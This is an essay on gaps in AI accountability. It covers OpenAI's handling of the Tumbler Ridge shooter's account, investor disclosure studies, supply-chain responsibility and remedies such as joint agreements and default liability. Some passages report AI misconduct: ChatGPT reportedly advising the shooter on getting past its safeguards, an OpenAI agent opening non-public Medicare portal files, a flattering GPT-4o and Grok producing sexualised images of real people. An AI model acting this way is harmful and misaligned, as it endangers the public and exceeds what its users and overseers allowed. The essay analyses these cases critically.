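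On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the shootings (Hindustan Times, *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities*, 2026).

Accounts differ on how OpenAI made its decision. UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees debated what to do and that some urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities. Lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the RCMP and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this in *New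 lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). He said that the head of global affairs had no part in the decision and that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon.

OpenAI had serious reasons to set a high threshold for referring users to the police. It told CityNews (*Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026) that an unannounced police visit can distress the account holder and that referrals raise privacy concerns. Many people who write about violence are harmless, and a lower threshold would send the police to more of them.

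Suppose reviewers see 1,000 worrying accounts, and two of the owners will later attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company might refer 20 accounts to the police, including one of the two. Under a looser rule, it might refer 200 and include both, which means referring another 179 harmless people to catch the second attacker. Needless visits would upset people, but the looser rule could still be worthwhile because a killing can't be undone. The police could also check their own records before deciding whether to visit anyone.

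The shooter's other records are the best argument for a lower threshold for alerting the police. OpenAI had her conversations, but she also had a history of mental health contacts with the police, and elsewhere online she had described psychotic breaks and an interest in mass shooters. A reviewer who has only the chats is badly placed to decide whether an attack is imminent, but can more easily judge whether the police might have good reason to look further.

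The ban achieved little because she opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the police released her name.

The model's answers may also have been a problem. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) relays reports by the magazine *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had made and advised her on how to avoid the chatbot's safeguards. If those reports are right, OpenAI needed to change how the model responded as well as improve its referral rule.

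### What OpenAI changed, and who can investigate

OpenAI began revising its referral rules with mental health and law enforcement experts some months before O'Leary's letter of 26 February. The new rules allow a referral even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account now. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

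Someone has to go back to old cases to apply a new rule to them. In March, Evan Solomon, the AI minister, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The request was sensible because other accounts may have fallen just short of the old threshold.

In April, Sam Altman apologised to the community in a letter, quoted by DW, for not alerting the police to the banned account. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to The Next Web (2026).

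Outside investigators have had trouble getting evidence from OpenAI about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked the company for its policies and details of its products' interactions with the shooter. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not comply. The commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI then asked a court to review the order. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general also said the company had refused to give the government the chat history.

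OpenAI gave information to the police, and it has reason to be careful about sharing private conversations. But the commissioner is investigating how the company handles personal information, and can't do that well if the company chooses which evidence to provide.

By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It has asked a federal court in California to dismiss them all, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

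Mark Stacey, who lost his wife in the shooting, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist. Therapists in California have a duty to protect people their patients threaten, and he argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

The comparison is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient, while OpenAI's reviewers had only an account to read. Still, they did read it, and OpenAI already accepts some responsibility for acting on what its reviewers find. *Our commitment to community safety* states that OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. If the court accepts OpenAI's argument, this will remain a rule that OpenAI sets for itself and can change.

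### The files on an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the event.

Telling the government mattered because OpenAI could not deal with the incident alone. OpenAI could restrict its agent and search the agent's records to see which files it had opened, but only the portal's operators could close the gap on their side, check whether anyone else had used it, and work out whose information was in the files. Unless they had already noticed the access, they couldn't start until September.

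A developer may want to be sure of the facts before it contacts a government, since a mistaken report wastes time and causes alarm. Article 73 of the AI Act addresses this by allowing an incomplete first report. The article would not have applied to this event in Australia, but its usual 15-day limit is a helpful comparison. OpenAI would have met that limit only if it had learned of the access in the last six days of August.

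The delay before August is a different problem. A flattering chatbot annoys its users, who complain within days, but when an agent opens a file it shouldn't, the person who gave it the task may see only the finished work, and the person whose file it opened sees nothing. The developer and the website's owner therefore have to check their logs for such access.

### What companies tell investors

Reports under Article 73 go to the authorities, not the public. People outside a company mostly learn of incidents from journalists, researchers and court papers. American securities law is a partial exception. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must publish risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements.

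In *Whose Risks Count*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how well these filings cover the harm AI does. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used two Claude models to sort the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the event, so they could check whether the company had disclosed the type of risk involved.

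| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Share of the 1,901 incidents |
|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 0.4% |
| Never | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about the kind of risk involved in the Gemini incident, but it disclosed nothing that matched the search incident, before or afterwards.

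Across the whole sample, companies disclosed the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security faults, but only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information and the concentration of power. A carmaker can face a lawsuit and a recall after a crash. But when harm falls on the public at large, often nobody is in a position to sue, so the harm may never become a cost that investors care about.

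Differences in how much companies disclose don't fully explain the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year to estimate what share the company would have disclosed beforehand by chance. For social system harms, the expected share was 29%, but the actual share was 1%.

Disclosure has improved for harms other than social system harms. The share of all incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, the share was still 96% in the period since 2024.

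Companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they provided the AI system, but in only 24% where they just deployed it. A bank's shareholders may therefore hear less about the risks of software the bank bought than the vendor's shareholders do. The researchers suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss risks specific to AI.

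Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, in their securities filings. This count excludes explanations published elsewhere, such as OpenAI's full account of the GPT-4o update on its website, so it doesn't show that companies hid the other incidents.

The sample also leaves out some of the most important developers. Three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no SEC-registered company. OpenAI is not registered, so none of its three cases described above could be among the 1,901, even though it was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The databases rely on press coverage, which favours large companies in English-speaking countries, and they miss incidents that nobody reported.

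Using language models to code the incidents and passages is a smaller worry. On samples of 100 of each, the main model's codes closely matched a human coder's. But the second model, which checked part of the main model's work, came from the same developer and may make some of the same mistakes.

The study's matching could count a general warning about AI errors as disclosure of a specific failure, so a stricter test would have found that companies disclosed even less. The study also can't show whether undisclosed incidents cost companies money.

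Even good disclosure might not make a system safer. Injuries at American mines did fall after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, but in the AI cases that Allmendinger and colleagues describe, companies acted under more direct pressure. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

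## Which duties the division leaves with nobody

Every team and company in the chain can do its own job well and still leave a duty undone. This can happen in four ways:

- Nobody has the duty, often because each party assumes it belongs to another.
- Somebody has the duty but lacks the knowledge to carry it out, like an engineer who has to assess the risks of a tool for a hospital she has never visited.
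- Somebody has the knowledge but lacks the authority or the incentive to act on it. OpenAI's testers thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, but the launch went ahead.
- Somebody with little control takes the blame, and the people who could have prevented the harm carry on as before.

The right fix depends on why nobody is carrying out a duty. Assigning it to an engineer doesn't help if she can't see the problem.

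### Tasks that three teams can leave out

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework groups risk management work under four headings. Govern covers an organisation's policies and procedures, Map covers finding the risks, Measure covers testing for them, and Manage covers prioritising and dealing with them.

Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *Governing Ethical Gaps in Distributed AI Development*, ask what happens when three separate units try to follow this framework. One unit develops the model, one tests it and one handles cybersecurity. They could be departments of one company or three different companies. Part of their division of the work looks like this:

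| Stage | Development | Testing | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | Decides what data it needs and cleans it | No task | Checks that sources are secure and data stays private |
| Building the model | Trains and validates the model | Measures the model and gives feedback | No task |
| Monitoring | Tracks performance and updates the model | Keeps checking performance and retests after updates | Watches for threats |

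The units divide the work by stage and by skill, but many of NIST's tasks apply to the whole project. Swaminathan and Danks name three tasks under Govern for which no unit is mainly responsible. These are understanding and documenting legal requirements, encouraging everyone to put safety first, and handling risks from outside suppliers.

If the finished system discriminates, the testers can say they didn't build it, and the developers can say their job was to make a model that worked. Swaminathan and Danks add that contracts between such units may settle legal liability but almost never mention ethical risks.

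The paper treats three units as an easy case. It leaves out the people who collect the data, and predicts that adding more units would only open more gaps. But it argues from an imagined project, so it can't show how often real projects leave duties with nobody. A large company would probably have a legal or compliance department, which could take on at least two of the three tasks.

### When a data supplier changes its records

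Supplier risk is the easiest of the three tasks to trace. Suppose three units like these run a bank's lending system, which uses address records from a data broker. To save money, the broker starts treating everyone in a block of flats as one household, so the system now counts the neighbours' unpaid debts against an applicant.

Say the bank receives 10,000 applications a month and normally refuses 20% of them. Only 300 come from the affected buildings. If the refusal rate there rises from 20% to 50%, the bank refuses 150 of those people instead of 60. Its overall refusal rate rises from 20% to 20.9%, which could look like normal monthly variation.

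The development unit tracks overall performance and sees little change. The cybersecurity unit confirms that the data came from the real broker over a secure connection. The testing unit retests the model after updates, but nobody has updated it. Although all three units have done their jobs, 90 more people a month don't get a loan.

To prevent this, someone had to make the broker announce changes, check how each change affected different groups of applicants, and have the power to reject the new records. Swaminathan and Danks propose that the units sign a "joint accountability agreement" to cover duties like these. It would set out:

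- each unit's role and resources;
- the laws that apply;
- a shared method for managing risk;
- standards for safety, ethics and performance;
- who is liable;
- how the units will monitor and audit the work;
- how the arrangement can end.

They leave the details to the parties. The bank's agreement could make one manager in the development unit responsible for the broker. She would get 30 days' notice of any change to the records, and the testing unit would compare refusals by type of housing before the change went live. If the figures looked wrong, the cybersecurity unit would keep the old records in use. The agreement should also say who reviews past applications if a bad change gets through. Otherwise, the bank would fix the data but overlook the people it had already refused.

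An agreement can still give a duty to the wrong unit. In the split that Swaminathan and Danks suggest, the testing unit takes on much of the Manage work, which includes responding to risks. But in their table, only the development unit changes the model, so the testers couldn't carry out that duty without its help. Parts of Govern and Measure also go to more than one unit, so each shared task would still need someone to make the final decision.

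### Why engineers place responsibility elsewhere

An agreement like this depends on people accepting the duties it assigns. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who work on AI. The participants came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects, and lived in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They generally accepted that AI could do harm, but many thought that addressing the harms of their own systems was a job for someone earlier or later in the chain.

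Widder and Nafus connect this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. An engineer can use a part without knowing how it works, which lets people specialise and saves a lot of time. But modularity also encourages engineers to treat everything outside their own part as somebody else's concern, including the people the finished product affects.

People's reasons for not taking responsibility varied with where they worked in the chain. One person compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machines and can't stop a customer from turning the pipes into gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing parts thought that whoever deployed the final service should deal with any bias. A technical lead whose company sold virtual reality services to defence clients was much closer to the users, but he didn't take responsibility either,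 and he was glad that programme managers kept him away from them.

Some of these people didn't know enough to do what a checklist asked. A student building software to detect cancer didn't know how the X-ray machine worked or how its light affected the images. Another participant had to complete a privacy questionnaire about a speech dataset but couldn't answer the questions about storage because the IT department handled it. A longer form wouldn't have helped either of them. Some teams passed such forms to contractors, who presumably knew even less about the product.

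Some of the engineers worried about their reputations or felt uncomfortable when friends asked about their work. One team removed parts of its tools that would have made it easy to turn a system that detects faces into one that identifies people. Others could still make that change, but it would take more effort.

The study is small, and all but one of the participants identified as men. The interviews also took place before the latest AI products and the EU's documentation duties. They plausibly explain how engineers come to think this way, but they can't show how common the attitude is or how much harm it causes.

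### People who know but don't act

At one company that Widder and Nafus describe, software engineers often filled in the ethics assessments. A user experience researcher who talked to customers thought he might fill them in better, but said it wasn't his role.

Another participant watched videos from a client that wanted to track the movements of garment workers, who worked from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. She realised that the system would record workers on a break as doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. The delay worked only because she had watched the videos and her colleagues shared her reluctance. Quietly delaying a project also doesn't create a rule against similar ones.

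Incentives can stop even people who have the authority to act. Some participants feared that ethics discussions would slow sales or lose their company customers. The same incentives may explain why companies' securities filings almost never cover the kinds of harm that affect the public at large. A company that knows about a specific problem may still be slow to tell the people who need to act, as OpenAI was with the files its agent opened on the Australian Medicare portal.

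### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how the human operator closest to a failure in an automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice in flying by hand, and they had to take over in an emergency. If investigators blame only "pilot error", the people who designed the cockpit and the training have less reason to change them.

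The loan officer who missed 70 of the system's 100 errors is in a similar position. She signed off on all 70, although the bank chose the system and decided how many cases she had to review. Anthropic's usage policy requires that she have the authority to overrule the system, but that isn't enough if she has two minutes per case and no way to tell which recommendations are wrong.

Elish's idea can excuse too much if people apply it to every operator. A clinician who has time to read a clear warning about a dangerous drug and ignores it deserves some of the blame. But if an operator lacked the information, the time or the authority to prevent a mistake, at least part of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the job.

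### Do learning systems create gaps that nobody can fill?

Some philosophers think that even well-designed jobs would sometimes leave nobody responsible for what an AI does. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the common view that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it works, and an operator who understands the manual can predict what it will do. A machine that learns can develop behaviour that neither its maker nor its operator chose or could have predicted. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes it can't justly hold anyone responsible.

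Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that this is really several problems:

- In a culpability gap, a system does harm but nobody deserves blame or punishment for it.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain to others what happened and why.
- In a public accountability gap, officials can't give citizens a proper account of a decision.
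- In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or don't feel moved to act on it.

Cases that look alike can involve different gaps. The engineers who thought harm was someone else's job had an active responsibility gap. TeamBank, which refused a loan because of a score it couldn't explain, had an accountability gap. Requiring SCHUFA to explain the score could have closed that gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace the gaps to organisations and laws as well as technology, so a more predictable model would remove only some of them.

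Other writers reply that most of these gaps exist because people failed to assign duties. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson argues that whether a gap appears depends on human choices, not on the technology's complexity. People can decide in advance who must test a system, who must monitor it and who must pay when it goes wrong.

In a related argument, Hilbert compares a model developer to a manufacturer of fair dice. The manufacturer doesn't choose which number comes up, but it does choose how many sides the dice have. If five identical rolls in a row would cause damage, it can foresee that this will occasionally happen, and can change the design or warn users. A developer likewise chooses how a language model learns, though not each answer it gives. Hilbert thinks the chain of human decisions would break only if a system could replace its goals with ones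 that no person had influenced.

This is a good argument about who should pay, but it is less convincing about who deserves blame. Suppose everyone involved in a lending system tests it carefully, and it still fails in a way that no one could reasonably have foreseen. Matthias may be right that blaming any of them would be unfair. Even then, the victim can receive compensation, and somebody can have a duty to correct the system. Few of the failures described so far look like this one. In the broker's case, for example, someone only needed to ask the broker what it had changed, not predict how a learning system would behave.

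### One owner for both Grok and X

If duties go missing because several parties share the work, putting all of it in one company might solve the problem. Swaminathan and Danks suggest that a single point of oversight could stop duties from being missed between units. Elon Musk's xAI is a useful test because it trained the Grok models and had also owned the social network X since March 2025.

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could ask Grok to alter photos of real people, and Grok undressed some of them or put them in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that they included children. The scale is uncertain. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites *The New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, for a figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised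 images of women in nine days. LexisNexis (2026) cites a CCDH estimate of three million images of women and children within days. Vergnolle cites a CCDH figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

X first limited the tool to paying subscribers and then changed course under pressure from European regulators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. A European Commission official said X's measures hadn't convinced the Commission. Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images even when users said the people in them hadn't consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

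The same group trained Grok, ran the network where the pictures appeared and could block them, so no warning had to pass between companies. But Vergnolle writes that X's three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act never assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Internal documents reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

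Vergnolle argues that X had to assess the risk because Grok was either part of its service or closely related to it. That seems reasonable, since people were using Grok on X. But this is her own legal analysis, from a study she has not yet published, and the Commission had not ruled on the question when she wrote in December 2026.

The law also continued to treat the group's companies separately. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), which concerns the company that provides X, on 12 January. On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in that investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United Kingdom*. In an October update, Ofcom (2026) explained that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service because of gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots.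 Ofcom could therefore investigate an illegal image made on X, but not the same image made by the same model in the standalone service.

Neither Ofcom nor the European Commission appears to have decided whether X broke the law over the images. By 14 October, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not issued a provisional view. It had found that some unverified accounts could still reach pornography on X, and X changed its service in response. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation on 26 January, and Vergnolle still treated it as open on 3 December.

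Ofcom still got results where it couldn't investigate. After talks with the regulator, xAI, now called SpaceXAI, blocked people from making pictures of real people in revealing clothes with standalone Grok. The company later stopped people in Britain from making pornography with the tool. It evidently had the technical ability to restrict Grok and used that ability under outside pressure.

OpenAI, which also controlled both its model and its service, withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within five days, while its users were complaining about it. On X, the people who asked Grok for these pictures often got what they wanted, and the people in the pictures may not have been Grok's customers. Having one company run both the model and the service can solve the problem of missing knowledge and put all the technical controls in one place. But it doesn't give the company a reason to protect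 people who aren't paying it, so in Grok's case the company acted largely because of outside pressure.

### Comparing the repairs

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* reports that few companies with principles for ethical AI define who is responsible for applying them in everyday work. The easiest fix is to name one person for each duty, so that a worried engineer at least knows whom to call. But if that person can't delay a launch or spend money, naming them only determines who will be blamed when something goes wrong.

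A shared-responsibility table lists which company handles each task. Cloud computing providers have used such tables for years. Typically the provider secures its data centres, and the customer decides who can log in. The empty cells are the most useful part because they show which tasks nobody has. The table by Swaminathan and Danks would have shown the bank that its testers did nothing when the data changed.

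These tables work less well when harm comes from several parts acting together. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that each party can reduce the dangers in its own component without reducing the harm people suffer. It compares this with the response to Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans. After the levees failed, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, though weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. For a lending system, somebody should check who ends up without a loan, even when every row of the table has an owner.

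Joint agreements can do more than tables because they can give one company a right to information from another and set a penalty for withholding it. But they take time, lawyers and bargaining power that a small lender may lack, and Swaminathan and Danks concede that such agreements need more trust than competitors may have in each other.

Widder and Nafus suggest a similar arrangement, in which customers question their suppliers and add what they learn to the model's documentation. They point out that this doesn't guarantee that the people a system harms will be heard. They also describe a more radical option, building software together with the people it will affect. One team did this with community health workers in North Carolina, meeting weekly for 19 months and biweekly for six more to create a patient intake form. That might be worth the time for a clinic's software, but a company couldn't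 do it for every use of a general-purpose model.

Pooled monitoring data helps when each party sees only part of a problem. Companies already share databases of known child abuse images, and *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* presents such sharing as a way to cut costs and hold companies to public goals. These databases are clearly useful, since most of Anthropic's child safety reports come from matches against them. But Grok was creating new images, which wouldn't match anything in a database until someone found and added them. Sharing data also raises privacy problems, and someone still has to act on the data.

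The last fix is to make one party liable by default, so that a victim doesn't have to work out which company caused the harm. Hilbert describes several examples from other industries. American law on polluted sites makes each contributor liable for its share of the clean-up, and a company that disagrees has to prove its case. A tax on every vaccine dose funds compensation for injuries, and operators of nuclear plants pay into a common insurance pool. For AI, Hilbert suggests presuming that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The company could escape liability by showing that it had taken adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

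This is the only one of the five that directly changes how much a company pays for harm. Someone shown in a picture Grok made wouldn't have to prove exactly what was wrong with Grok's safeguards, because the company would have to defend them. The danger is that a company could end up paying for things it couldn't control, as with making developers liable for every unfair loan refusal.

| Repair | What it fixes best | Main cost or weakness | Evidence so far |
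|---|---|---|---|
| Named owners | Duties that nobody has | May create a scapegoat if the owner has no power | Some practitioners report that clear routes to senior staff help |
| Shared-responsibility tables | Duties that fall between companies | Misses harms that several parts cause together | Long use in cloud computing, which shows they are workable but not that they prevent harm from AI |
| Joint agreements | Unassigned duties and missing information | Negotiation, trust and unequal bargaining power | Swaminathan and Danks propose them but report no trial |
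| Pooled monitoring data | Missing knowledge | Privacy, and no power to act | Works for known abuse images |
| One party liable by default | Missing incentives, and proof that victims can't get | May charge a company for things it can't control | In use for pollution, vaccines and nuclear power |

Experience from other industries is better evidence about compensation than about safety. Hilbert notes that the vaccine fund makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. This shows that people can receive money when the cause is uncertain, but not that the fund makes vaccines safer or that a similar one would make AI safer.

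Combining several of these would make sense for the bank's loans. The bank could be liable by default, because the applicant knows who refused her. It could then recover money from the broker or the developer if either had broken the agreement. A named manager with the power to suspend the system would make such claims less likely.

If a fraudster uses a private copy of an open-weight model to cheat someone, the victim has no known company to hold liable. A fund like the one that compensates people injured by vaccines could pay the victim without anyone having to identify the model. But somebody would have to decide which developers contribute, and a developer that gives its model away may have no sales to tax.
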